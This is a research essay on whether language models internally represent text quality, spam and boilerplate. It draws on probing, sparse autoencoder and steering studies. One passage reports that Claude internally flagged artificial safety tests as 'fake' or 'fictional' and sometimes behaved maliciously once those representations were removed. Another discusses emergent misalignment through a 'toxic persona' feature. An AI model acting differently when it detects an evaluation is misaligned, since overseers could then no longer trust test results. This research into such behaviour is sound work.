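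So a probe can recover at least part of one filter's score from a generative model. This doesn't show that the model separates spam from prose, because all 15,000 documents had passed the filter, and the cookie notice and the tile page would have failed it. A model might separate a 3 from a 5 poorly and still recognise both of those pages as low quality.

The probes were also nonlinear, so part of the accuracy for any one model may come from the probe itself. But the probe was the same for every model, so differences in accuracy between models must come from their hidden states.

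Topic is a bigger problem because, if pages rated 5 are mostly lessons on a few school subjects, a probe can partly predict the score by recognising the subject. Fan and colleagues also fitted probes for topic, and the standard model came last there as well. The other models' better results on the quality probe may therefore only reflect that they represent topic better. Length is less of a worry than usual, because cutting every document off at 100 tokens hides most of the variation in length.

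### What labels in the training text changed

The extra information, or metadata, stood between two special markers, either before or after the document. The models had to predict the metadata only when it came after the document. When it came before, they could use it as a hint. A tenth of the text had no metadata, so that the models would also work on plain text.

The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks. The fine-grained score is the classifier's raw output written as a two-digit number from 25 to 50.

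| Metadata | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, rounded to 3, 4 or 5 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, fine-grained | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |

A model trained with the address or the fine-grained score before each document matched the standard model's final accuracy after 60 billion tokens, while the standard model took 100 billion.

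The standard model did worst on the quality probe, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign of limited understanding of higher-level concepts. Based on the argument in the previous section, the low accuracy may instead mean that tracking the score would have done little to improve the model's predictions. In a corpus that contains only educational pages, the difference between scores of 3 and 5 may barely affect which words come next once the model has recognised the topic and format.

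One result supports this explanation. The model trained with fine-grained scores after each document predicted those scores very accurately when the team had it write them out. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can therefore compute something close to FineWeb-Edu's score if training rewards it, so the standard model was probably limited more by what its training rewarded than by its capacity.

A score placed before the document gives a less direct incentive. The model learns how the words of a page depend on its score, which is *p*(text | score). By Bayes' rule,

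*p*(score | text) ∝ *p*(score) · *p*(text | score)

so a model that has learned this dependence has what it needs to infer the score of an unlabelled page. Nothing forces it to make the inference, but the unlabelled tenth of the training text gives it some reason to. When the team probed for topic, they left the space for metadata empty. The same presumably holds for the quality probes, since otherwise a probe could just read the label.

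The effect of web addresses is more interesting because they contain no score. Fan and colleagues note that the domain usually reflects a page's format and quality, while the rest of the address usually reflects its topic. A model that has seen millions of addresses may learn what kind of site a passage probably comes from, and the kind of site predicts the filter's score.

This seems to conflict with Higuchi and colleagues' experiment on artificial grammars, in which labels made a text's source harder to decode. But that effect appeared after five tokens and had mostly disappeared after 50 to 100, while Fan and colleagues probed at the hundredth token. The quality probes are worth repeating at the fifth or tenth token, where labels might make quality harder to decode.

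Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) used the same architecture and corpus in an earlier study, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They found that addresses alone raised average benchmark accuracy from 46.7 to 47.8, while addresses combined with rounded quality scores lowered it to 46.1. They suggest that the groups a model infers from addresses may differ from the groups defined by the scores. Differences of about a point between training runs are weak evidence, but the suggestion is compatible with the probing results. A probe could work out the educational score from a model that sorts pages by kind of site, even if the model has no category for educational value.

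Making the score more decodable doesn't necessarily make a model better. Among models that had to predict the score after the document, the one with fine-grained scores did slightly better on the quality probe than the one with rounded scores. But it did worse on the topic probe, especially in the early layers, and its benchmark average was 46.8, compared with 47.1 for the model with rounded scores. Fan and colleagues think it specialized too much in predicting the score.

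### Attention to five empty tokens

In another experiment, Fan and colleagues added five new tokens to a model's vocabulary and placed them, always in the same order, before 90% of the training sequences, so the tokens gave the model no information about the documents. This model averaged 47.1 on the benchmarks, between the standard model and the best of the others.

The five tokens are identical for every document, so anything specific to a document must lie in how the model uses them. In attention, each position in the text draws on itself and earlier positions, with weights that sum to 1. The team compared how much weight the five tokens received in the last layer for documents of low, medium and high quality. The fourth token received significantly less in high-quality documents. The team then combined the attention weights from each document's first 100 tokens into one vector and measured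 the distances between these vectors. On average, documents of different quality were further apart than documents of the same quality.

This is closer to a probe than it looks. The weight on an earlier token depends on the product of a query vector *q*, computed from the current hidden state *h*, and a key vector *k*, computed from the earlier token. If *W* is the matrix that turns hidden states into queries, and we leave out normalisation and the adjustment for distance, then

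*q* · *k* = (*W h*) · *k* = *h* · (*W*ᵀ*k*)

Only the start markers and the other new tokens come before the fourth token, so its key is the same in every document. The product is then a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, which is what a linear probe computes. A model that had never seen a quality label had in effect built a linear read-out whose value differed between quality levels. However, the attention weights have to sum to 1, so the fourth token could also lose weight because other tokens gained it.

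Other evidence in the study shows why the finding doesn't establish that the model uses quality. When a web address came before the document, much of the attention went to the first part of the address, such as "https://", which carries no information about the page. Training with only that part gave an average of 46.6, no better than the standard model, while training with only the domain gave 47.2. Heavy attention to a token therefore doesn't reliably indicate that the token helps. Blocking attention to the fourth token and measuring the effect on predictions would have been a more direct test.

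A second weakness is that a language model wrote the documents to represent three levels of quality, and a model asked for a bad document may well exaggerate its flaws. However, the team found no comparable separation when they grouped documents by topic or format, so the pattern doesn't look like a by-product of either.

### Filters that are already probes

There is another route to the question, which needs no new experiment. Several filters are themselves small classifiers or regressors on top of a frozen language model. FineWeb-Edu's scorer is a linear regression on vectors from an embedding model, so

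score(*x*) = *w* · *e*(*x*) + *b*

where *e*(*x*) is the vector for document *x*. A linear probe on the same vectors can recover the score perfectly, at least before rounding, because the filter is such a probe.

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, built filters of this kind for 20 languages. Their frozen model is XLM-RoBERTa, which supports 100 languages and has 279 million parameters. It turns the first 512 tokens of a page into hidden states, which the filter averages into a vector of 768 numbers. A network with one hidden layer of 256 units then computes the score from this vector. For each language, they trained the network to distinguish up to 80,000 reference texts, such as exam questions and conversations with an assistant, from the same number of random web pages.

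The added network has about 197,000 parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the frozen model. Computing the vectors for all 20 languages took around 4,000 hours on H100 processors, and training a classifier on them took a few minutes on an ordinary processor. Language models trained on the selected text matched the MMLU score of models trained on the unfiltered corpus after as little as 15% of the training tokens.

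Any weighted sum of the numbers in *e*(*x*) can be decoded from *e*(*x*), even one with random weights, so being able to decode the filter's score shows little by itself. How well such a small head predicts labels from another source is more informative. FineWeb-Edu's regression could adjust only one weight per number in the vector, yet it predicted Llama's ratings well enough to serve as the filter. The embedding model must therefore have already arranged documents in a way that matches Llama's ratings of educational value fairly well.

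A head can be useful without measuring anything like cleanliness. The filters in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* were logistic regressions on frozen embeddings, so their scores could also be read from those embeddings. The OpenOrca filter still failed that paper's data-conditioning test.

Does any of this carry over to generative models? Suppose that a linear map *A* could predict the embedding model's vector from a generative model's hidden state *h*(*x*), with some error ε:

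*e*(*x*) = *A h*(*x*) + *c* + ε(*x*)

Substituting this into the filter's formula gives

score(*x*) = (*A*ᵀ*w*) · *h*(*x*) + (*w* · *c* + *b*) + *w* · ε(*x*)

The first two terms form a linear probe on the generative model, and the last is the probe's error. The probe can therefore be accurate even if the generative model doesn't reproduce everything in the embedding, as long as errors are small along *w*, the one direction the filter uses.

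Whether a filter's score can also be read from a generative model's hidden states has to be tested, and there are reasons for doubt. XLM-RoBERTa was trained to fill in masked words, so its state at each position reflects text on both sides, while a generative model's state reflects only the text so far. Averaging over 512 tokens also suppresses local detail that can dominate the state at a single token. Developers usually train embedding models further to place related texts close together, which may make document-level properties more prominent than next-word prediction does. The Qwen results suggest that the score can be read despite these differences, but Fan and colleagues used nonlinear probes, which can't show whether a single direction would be enough.

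The argument also doesn't apply to many filters. DCLM's fastText classifier learns its own word vectors, and QuRating and the optimal-control method train their scorers by fine-tuning a whole language model. These filters' scores may be just as easy to decode from a frozen model, but their design doesn't guarantee it.

### Quality by neighbourhood

Aharoni and Goldberg showed in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) that sentence vectors from pretrained language models fall into groups that match domains such as law or medicine, even without labels. They used this to select training data.

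*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026), a method from Google, applies a similar idea to quality. It groups documents by the similarity of their embeddings into a tree, in which large clusters split into smaller ones. The algorithm starts at the top, samples *N* documents from a cluster and has a language model judge them. It keeps the whole cluster if nearly all are good, discards it if nearly all are bad, and moves down to the smaller clusters inside if the sample is mixed.

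The method comes with a guarantee. Let α be the largest share of good documents that a sample may contain if the algorithm is to discard the cluster, and let *K* be the number of clusters it ends up keeping or discarding. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of good documents among all discarded ones is at most

α + √( ln(1.3*K*/δ) / *N* )

For example, with 1,000 clusters, 1,000 samples from each and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.10. If α is also 0.10, at most a fifth of the discarded documents are good. The algorithm needs at most 2*KN* judgements, here 2 million, regardless of the number of documents.

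All of this depends on *K* being small. Busa-Fekete and colleagues assume that the tree contains a modest number of clusters that are mostly good or mostly bad. If good and bad pages were scattered evenly through the embedding space, the algorithm would keep splitting until it reached single documents. In their experiments, a language model judged pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt. Models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters did better on eight benchmarks when trained on the filtered text than when trained on a random sample. They also did better than models trained on text selected by FineWeb-Edu's own filter, but the team calls that comparison inconclusive because the two methods used different language models as judges.

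The positions of documents in the embedding space therefore reflect some of what the FineWeb-Edu prompt rewards. But neighbours in that space tend to share a subject and a format. The algorithm could accept a whole cluster of chemistry lessons and reject a whole cluster of product listings without comparing good chemistry lessons with bad ones. By design, it gives every document in a pure cluster the same verdict. This fits the finding in *Organize the Web* that topic and format account for much of the benefit of the FineWeb-Edu filter. Clusters are therefore weak evidence that embeddings capture differences in quality within a topic.

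### From Swedish to French

Subject matter and vocabulary can't fully explain these scores, because some of them carry over to languages the classifier wasn't trained on. Turki and colleagues trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, using the same XLM-RoBERTa vectors as Messmer and colleagues' filters. It ranked French pages almost as a French classifier did.

The Nordic classifier separated French reference texts from ordinary French web pages almost perfectly, but its scores were low overall, with a 90th percentile of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Although the ranking still worked in French, a threshold chosen for Swedish would have discarded nearly all French text.

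To test whether the ranking was useful, the team trained billion-parameter models on French text selected by different filters and averaged each model's accuracy over eight benchmarks.

| Filter for the French text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Classifier trained on French | 40.9% |
| Classifier trained on other Romance languages | 40.6% |
| Classifier trained on Nordic languages | 41.5% |

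The Nordic and French filters are best regarded as equally good. Turki and colleagues stress that the Nordic filter scored 0.6 points higher, but changing only the random seed for the classifier's training sample moved French accuracy by 0.8 points. Matching the French filter is still notable for a classifier that had never seen French.

A fastText filter could not do this, since most Swedish words never occur in French. Swedish and French reference texts must have something in common that the frozen model maps to similar vectors. But Turki and colleagues go too far in claiming that the classifier can't have used surface patterns. They write that Nordic languages share no vocabulary or syntax with French, but Danish and French share the words "information" and "station".

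Layout is the more serious rival explanation. The reference texts include conversations and questions with answers, which look alike in every language. Someone could test this by rewriting the reference texts as continuous prose, retraining the Nordic classifier and checking whether it still ranks French pages the same way.

The team tried to make the task harder by changing the negative examples. These had been random web pages, which include a lot of advertising, menus and broken formatting, so a classifier could do well without recognising anything subtle. The team replaced them with pages that a first classifier had placed between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which were mostly fluent but of little use. For French, this raised benchmark accuracy from 40.9% to 41.7%. The gain is about as large as the variation between seeds, so it is only weak evidence that a classifier can use frozen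 vectors to separate useful pages from merely fluent ones, as well as from obvious junk.

### A fuller comparison

The experiments so far each cover a part of the question. Fan and colleagues probed generative models, but for one filter and on pages that had already passed it. The multilingual classifiers dealt with ordinary web text, but on top of an embedding model. A fuller test would fit probes for several filters to the same generative model, on text that no quality filter had touched:

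1. Take English pages from a crawl after extracting their text and removing exact copies, but before applying any rules about quality. Add extra spam and boilerplate, with labels, so that there is enough of both to study separately.
2. Cut every page to its first 512 tokens and score this shortened text with DCLM's classifier, FineWeb-Edu's, the four QuRating criteria and an n-gram model of Wikipedia.
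3. Run open models on the same tokens and save the hidden states at every layer, both at the last token and averaged over the page.
4. Record each page's topic, format and length, and its perplexity under the model being probed.
5. Fit linear probes for each filter's score and test them on pages from websites that were not in the training set.

The filter and the probe need to score the same 512 tokens, since otherwise their scores would be for different texts. The training set also needs to exclude whole websites, because a probe might otherwise learn to recognise a site's standard phrases.

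Perplexity should be one of the controls because a probe might predict a filter's score from the model's uncertainty, which would be a much less interesting result than finding a representation of quality. A model's last hidden state determines its next-token probabilities, so it carries information about how predictable the text is at that point. Predictability correlates with some quality scores, at least at the extremes.

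To take account of the controls, a researcher could compare two regressions. Let *R*²_c be the share of a score's variance that topic, format, length and perplexity explain together, and *R*²_f the share explained when the hidden state is added. Then

unique share = (*R*²_f − *R*²_c) / (1 − *R*²_c)

is the part of the remaining variance that the hidden state accounts for. If the controls explained 60% of FineWeb-Edu's score and the full regression 80%, the unique share would be half. A probe that looked strong on its own could have a unique share near zero. The shuffled-score control from the first section would show how large a share could arise by chance, and a network with random weights would show how much comes from the words alone.

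Comparing probes across filters would be the most informative part. A researcher could test how well the probe for FineWeb-Edu's score predicts DCLM's score on new pages, and repeat this for every other pair. If two filters correlate at 0.3 but their probes correlate at 0.7, the model might have a common scale that each filter approximates in its own way. The agreement might also be an artefact, since linear probes tend to rely on the directions in which hidden states vary most, and this alone can make two probes agree. Probes for properties unrelated to quality, such as whether a text is in the past tense, would give a baseline for this effect. If each probe instead tracked its own filter, and the probes disagreed as much as the filters do, the model would contain enough information to predict any filter's score without favouring one.

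The choice of model also matters. Mohri and colleagues trained models of the same size on filtered and unfiltered versions of one crawl, and comparing pairs like these would directly test the incentive described in the previous section. A model that had to predict spam during training should separate the tile page from the basalt paragraph more clearly, and after fewer words, than a model that never saw spam. The unfiltered model should have little or no advantage in distinguishing a page rated 3 from a page rated 5.

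## Does a model have internal features for spam and boilerplate, and does it use them?

The results in the previous section all depended on some filter's scores. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so researchers can use them to look for spam and boilerplate in the hidden states without starting from a filter.

Researchers have published dictionaries for many open models, and Neuronpedia, a public website, gives each feature its own page. A page usually shows how often the feature is active, a label, and the tokens the feature promotes most. A language model writes the label, typically after reading passages on which the feature is active. The promoted tokens come from a calculation:

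effect on token *t* = *uₜ* · *d*

Here *d* is the feature's direction, and *uₜ* is the vector the model uses to turn its last hidden state into a score for token *t*. The calculation skips the layers between the feature and the output, so it is most informative for features in late layers.

### Spam and the word "spam"

Pythia-70M, a very small open model with six layers, has a feature labeled "content related to spam or self-promotion" that is active on 1.5% of tokens. GPT-2 has a feature, active on 0.02% of tokens, that responds to the term "spam", according to Neuronpedia.

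If both labels are right, only the Pythia feature is relevant to text quality. The GPT-2 feature should be inactive on the tile page from the first section, which never uses the word "spam", but active on a careful encyclopedia article about email filters. Using it to find bad pages would therefore mean keeping the tile page and discarding the article.

The GPT-2 feature may partly concern spelling rather than the topic of spam. The word endings it promotes include "sterdam", "nesty" and "ilies", which complete "Amsterdam", "amnesty" and "families". All three endings follow the letters "am", which are also the last two letters of "spam".

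The Pythia label is doubtful too. It has no accuracy score, and the tokens the feature promotes, such as "antage" and "ures", have no obvious link to spam. The feature also sits after the second of six layers, where the model has combined little information from across a passage. The feature could be responding to a few phrases common in self-promotion.

A feature in a larger model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, also seems to respond to the word "spam" rather than to spam itself. Neuronpedia labels it "references to spam or unsolicited content". The tokens it promotes most are "spam", "Spam" and "SPAM", and it is active on about 60 of the 3 million tokens in the sample.

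I think the best candidate is a feature in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Neuronpedia describes it as responding to promotional content, especially calls to action and announcements of offers. It promotes "Join", "Please", "Enjoy" and "Visit", and suppresses words from technical prose such as "airfoil" and "hysteresis". The promoted words fit the label well, which is good evidence for the label because the labelling method used only the texts on which the feature is active.

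This feature is closer to representing a text's format than its quality. It would probably activate on the tile page, which ends with "Buy cheap basalt tiles today!", and also on a museum's invitation to an exhibition. The feature is active on 4% of tokens, and much of that text must be ordinary advertising.

### Cookie notices, repetition and licences

The evidence for boilerplate is more consistent. Neuronpedia lists a feature in Google's Gemma 2 that three different language models labeled, and all three labels describe cookie consent or privacy settings. It also lists a feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 for information about how websites use cookies. This Llama is a base model with no assistant training, so the feature must come from pretraining. The label of another Neuronpedia feature gives sample banner text in which visitors agree to cookies by continuing.

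Any one of these labels could be wrong, but they are unlikely to all be wrong. Cookie notices are also so common that it would be surprising if models had no such feature.

Neuronpedia describes a feature in the assistant version of Llama 3.1 as responding to highly repetitive text, most strongly when a word occurs many times in succession. As with spam, a different feature on Neuronpedia responds to the word "repeated" and strongly promotes it. Only the first feature would help the model recognise the tile page, and it might be only weakly active there, because the page repeats a phrase at intervals rather than a single word in succession.

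There are also features for licence terms. One on Neuronpedia responds to "license" in the headers of source files. Another, which Neuronpedia labels as concerning licensing and attribution, promotes "copyright" and "creativecommons".

None of these covers boilerplate in general. The nearest match is a Gemma 2 feature that Neuronpedia labels "boilerplate text and place names". This odd pairing suggests that the labelling model failed to find a clear pattern. Models may recognise many kinds of boilerplate separately, with no common category for them.

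That would still be enough for a probe to work. Suppose that a filter gives low scores to cookie notices, promotional text and repetition. A weighted sum of the three features,

score ≈ *b* − *w*₁ *f*(cookie notice) − *w*₂ *f*(promotion) − *w*₃ *f*(repetition)

could then predict the filter's score fairly well, although the model has no feature for quality. A successful linear probe therefore doesn't imply that quality is a single item in the model's own vocabulary of features.

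### Most labels are unreliable

All the findings so far depend on the accuracy of the feature labels. Meng, Guo and colleagues checked such labels while preparing training data for *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating better ones. They took 200 random features from a large dictionary for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and read the passages on which each was most active. For 155 features, the passages had no coherent pattern. The published label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, or 11.5% of the whole sample.

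This is one layer of one dictionary, and other dictionaries may be better. Meng and colleagues also noticed that well-labelled features were more common near the start of the dictionary. This is slight evidence in favour of the promotional feature in Gemma 3, which is number 297 of about 16,000 in a dictionary from the same collection.

However, searching by label makes things worse, because a search for "spam" across hundreds of thousands of labels will find matches even if most labels are wrong. For example, a search for search-engine optimisation would find a Gemma 3 feature on Neuronpedia with the label "seo strategy and marketing". Three other language models labelled the same feature as responding to names and dates, apostrophes in contractions, and punctuation in quoted or formatted text, respectively.

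A better check would be to run matched passages through the model. A feature for spam should be active on sales pages that never mention spam and inactive on good articles about spam. It should also respond more to a keyword-stuffed page selling tiles than to an honest advertisement for the same tiles.

### Features that separate machine text from human text

Machine-written text is not necessarily bad, but a detector for it, like a spam detector, has to recognise where a text came from without relying on accidental patterns in the data set.

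Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance. The feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In their data, machine texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space.

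Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a linear classifier on many features and tested it on new collections. The features came from dictionaries for four layers of Gemma-2-2B, and the classifier used each feature's highest activity anywhere in a document. The training data had 610,000 documents, including machine texts from 41 models. The table gives the AUC multiplied by 100.

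| Detector | Same collection | New test set | RAID benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, retrained as a detector | 99.8 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| Features of the ordinary Gemma-2-2B | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Same, only features with well-tested labels | 95.2 | 88.2 | 93.0 |
| Counts of grammar, punctuation and similar | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 |

For the third row, Dugan and colleagues kept a feature only if another model could use the feature's label to predict fairly accurately how active it would be on new documents.

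The second row is the most relevant. Nobody had trained this model or its dictionaries to detect machine text, yet their features detected it better on new collections than a model trained for the task. A punctuation quirk in one data set would probably not carry over so well. Document length could still contribute, because a longer document gives every feature more chances to reach a high value.

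Ordinary features contain a lot of information about whether a person or a machine wrote a text. But the classifier that shows this is a probe that combines features from four layers, so it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

### Descriptions in plain language

Fixed dictionaries have the drawback that someone must interpret every item. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used sentences instead. Their method, developed at Anthropic, starts from two copies of a language model. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single hidden state *h* and writes a description *z*. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training minimises

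‖*h* − reconstruction(*z*)‖²

A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse, which pushes the verbalizer to be informative. Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises snippets of text. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the hidden state at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor keeps learning.

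The first stage typically accounts for 30 to 40% of the variance in the hidden states. The final versions reached 60 to 80%.

Some of the descriptions are close to judgments of quality. When Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a comic couplet about a man and a carrot, one description mentioned "fragmentary amateur content with varied topics" and a casual, silly writing exercise.

There are two reasons to give this little weight. The first is that the method's descriptions often contain fabrications. This one quoted a line about a white jacket and a request to fix a poem as evidence of amateurishness, but neither was in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, so "amateur" could be right even though the quotations are wrong.

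The second is the verbalizer's initial training on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude was told to describe the features a language model would use to predict the next words, with register, genre and the writer's stance suggested as possibilities. The verbalizer therefore learned from the start to write about such things, and a remark about amateur writing may reflect the style of those summaries as much as the hidden state.

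Researchers can use the reconstructor to partly check a description's claims, because deleting a true claim tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The difference is noisy for individual claims, so a researcher could delete "amateur" from many descriptions and see whether the reconstructions get worse.

Editing a description is a stronger test. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of the couplet and made matching changes throughout. They then reconstructed a hidden state from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. Changing "amateur" to "professional" in the same way would test whether the model writes a better poem.

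### Information a model uses without naming it

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduces a different way to read hidden states. The Jacobian lens estimates which words a hidden state makes the model likely to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers compute

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, this or a later position) / ∂*h*(this layer, this position)

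over a thousand prompts. This matrix describes how a small change in the hidden state usually changes the model's final states. Multiplying a hidden state by *J* and applying the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of words.

Several of these readouts concern whether something is genuine. In artificial safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" appeared as Claude worked through the scenario. When Claude read suspicious search results, the lens showed signs of a prompt injection, which is text planted to make a model follow someone else's instructions. Removing the representations of "fake" and "fictional" sometimes made Claude behave maliciously when it hadn't before, so its behaviour did depend on them. However, recognising a staged scenario is quite different from recognising a spam page.

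The lens also shows why a missing readout proves little. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it processed the question. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages.

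This swap covered only the question, so the model might have recovered the language from the passage. A second experiment avoided this problem by making the change at every position. The model had to continue text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking the number of characters in a line. No numbers appeared in the lens, and changing the lens's numbers did not affect where the model broke its lines. When the model was asked how long the line was, the numbers appeared and the same change altered its answer.

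The paper reports that a model can use grammatical properties without their names appearing in the lens. When the model only had to predict the next word, it chose an adjective where one was needed, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. The word appeared at three positions when the model was asked for the part of speech. Quality could work the same way. A model might continue a spam page as spam without "spam" appearing in the lens, and the word might appear mainly when someone asks about quality.

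The paper's closest task to judging text quality is classifying a standard set of sentences as grammatical or not. Suppressing the ten strongest lens directions at every position, across many layers, had almost no effect on this task but made translation and sonnet writing much worse. So a model can judge at least one aspect of quality without relying on the representations that this lens reads.

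### What toxic training data changes

The most detailed evidence about how training text shapes an internal feature concerns toxicity, a common reason for pipelines to discard a page. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more clearly and is therefore easier to control.

They started with a toy model. A network with few dimensions has to store many features in directions that partly overlap. The researchers define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other,

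*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. Zero means that the feature has a direction to itself. If *E*ᵢ is high, changing one feature unavoidably changes another. For *N* features in *M* dimensions, the highest value of *E*ᵢ is at least

√( (*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) *M*) )

The small transformer had 12 features and 4 dimensions, so the limit was about 0.43, but the average entanglement was around 0.8. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell towards the average as the number of examples of it increased.

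They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, training two models at each step.

To measure how clearly each model represents toxicity, the researchers fitted a linear probe to each attention head, a component that moves information between positions. They used 8,960 texts that people had rated as toxic or not. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher for the model trained on 25% 4chan data than for the model trained on none. More importantly, more of its heads reached high accuracy. In a separate check, the researchers listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's best probe direction. About 6 were toxic for the model trained without 4chan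 data, compared with 11 for the model trained with it.

They then steered the model away from toxicity by shifting its 30 most accurate heads while it generated text. The table shows the output's average toxicity, on a scale of 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts. It also shows the model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
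|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without steering, but steering made it less toxic than the clean model at every strength. Toxicity under steering fell as the share of 4chan data increased to 10%, then rose again at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues say that developers should determine the best share by experiment, since 10% may be specific to the small models and data in the study.

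The fairest comparison is between models with similar loss. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its loss was much lower. This advantage practically disappeared on the other prompts, where the 4chan model with medium steering scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model with strong steering scored 13.3 at a loss of 2.88.

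The benefit extended beyond steering to DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO reduced toxicity on ToxiGen to 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the one with 10% 4chan data.

These results support the idea that a model needs to see bad text to represent it well. They are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the team measured entanglement only in the toy model. In Olmo-1B, the team measured probe accuracy and the effect of steering, and both could improve for other reasons.

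Steering also shows that toxicity directions can control what the model writes, which has not been shown for any spam feature on Neuronpedia. Someone could repeat the experiment with spam in place of 4chan. Spam may be harder, though, because much toxic text contains words that identify it as toxic.

### Does bad context lead to bad output?

Quality is easier to measure in chess because players have ratings. Adam Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small model to predict the next character in records of online games. The model never saw the players' ratings, but linear probes on its hidden states could distinguish strong players from weak ones.

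Karvonen then took the difference between the average hidden states for strong and weak players and added it to the model's hidden states during play. The effect was greatest in games that started with random moves, where the model normally played much worse. Steering raised its win rate in these games by a factor of about 2.6. A likely explanation is that random moves look like a weak player's, so the model predicted weak moves to follow, even though it was able to play better.

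A player's skill affects nearly every move, so training strongly favors a chess model that estimates it. This effect is probably much weaker for something like educational value, for the reasons given in the section on next-word prediction.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's Codex models examples containing subtle bugs. The models then wrote worse code than they did after correct examples, even when instructed to write correct code, and the gap grew with model size. This would be expected if the models inferred that the author was careless, but they might also have copied particular mistakes, and the experiment didn't examine hidden states.

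Later work connects an internal feature directly to the prediction of bad text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies why models that receive further training on incorrect advice start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Much of the explanation involves a sparse autoencoder feature that the paper calls a toxic persona. In one experiment, the researchers took the model as it was before this extra training, steered it towards the feature, and measured the change in loss on existing text:

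change = loss with steering − loss without steering

Steering lowered the loss on all the sets of incorrect advice and raised it on almost all the sets of correct advice. The change in loss could also be used to identify incorrect advice, with an average precision of 0.82 for single examples and 0.91 when averaged over 6,000 examples, where 1 is perfect.

This experiment comes closest of any here to showing that a feature for a kind of bad text matters for predicting the next word. Before anyone trained the model on incorrect advice, it already had a direction that made such advice easier to predict.

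Even so, the result doesn't show how much the model normally uses the feature. Steering lowered the loss, which suggests that the model was using the feature too little. If the model had already fully adjusted its predictions for bad advice, pushing it further in the same direction shouldn't have helped. Removing the feature while the model processes incorrect advice would show whether the model uses the feature at all.

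## Do models judge good writing by the same internal signal?

Most research on internal quality signals studies models that have been asked to grade a text, for example from 1 to 5. A signal is easier to find in this setting because the instruction names the property to judge, and the model has to reach some judgement before it can answer. In pretraining, the model only predicts the next token, so a signal that appears while it grades the tile page may be absent while it predicts "cheap basalt tiles" for the fourth time.

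### Predictable writing and good writing

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that post-training, the later stage that turns a next-word predictor into an assistant, makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely shifts its preferences as a judge towards predictable writing. If the model graded text by how well it could predict it, those preferences should have shifted more as its predictions changed.

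The same work shows how hard it is to separate predictability from quality. Its two authors tried to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but were equally good, and found that quality changed as well. They scored four sample pairs blind and preferred the ordinary story to the less predictable one in every pair.

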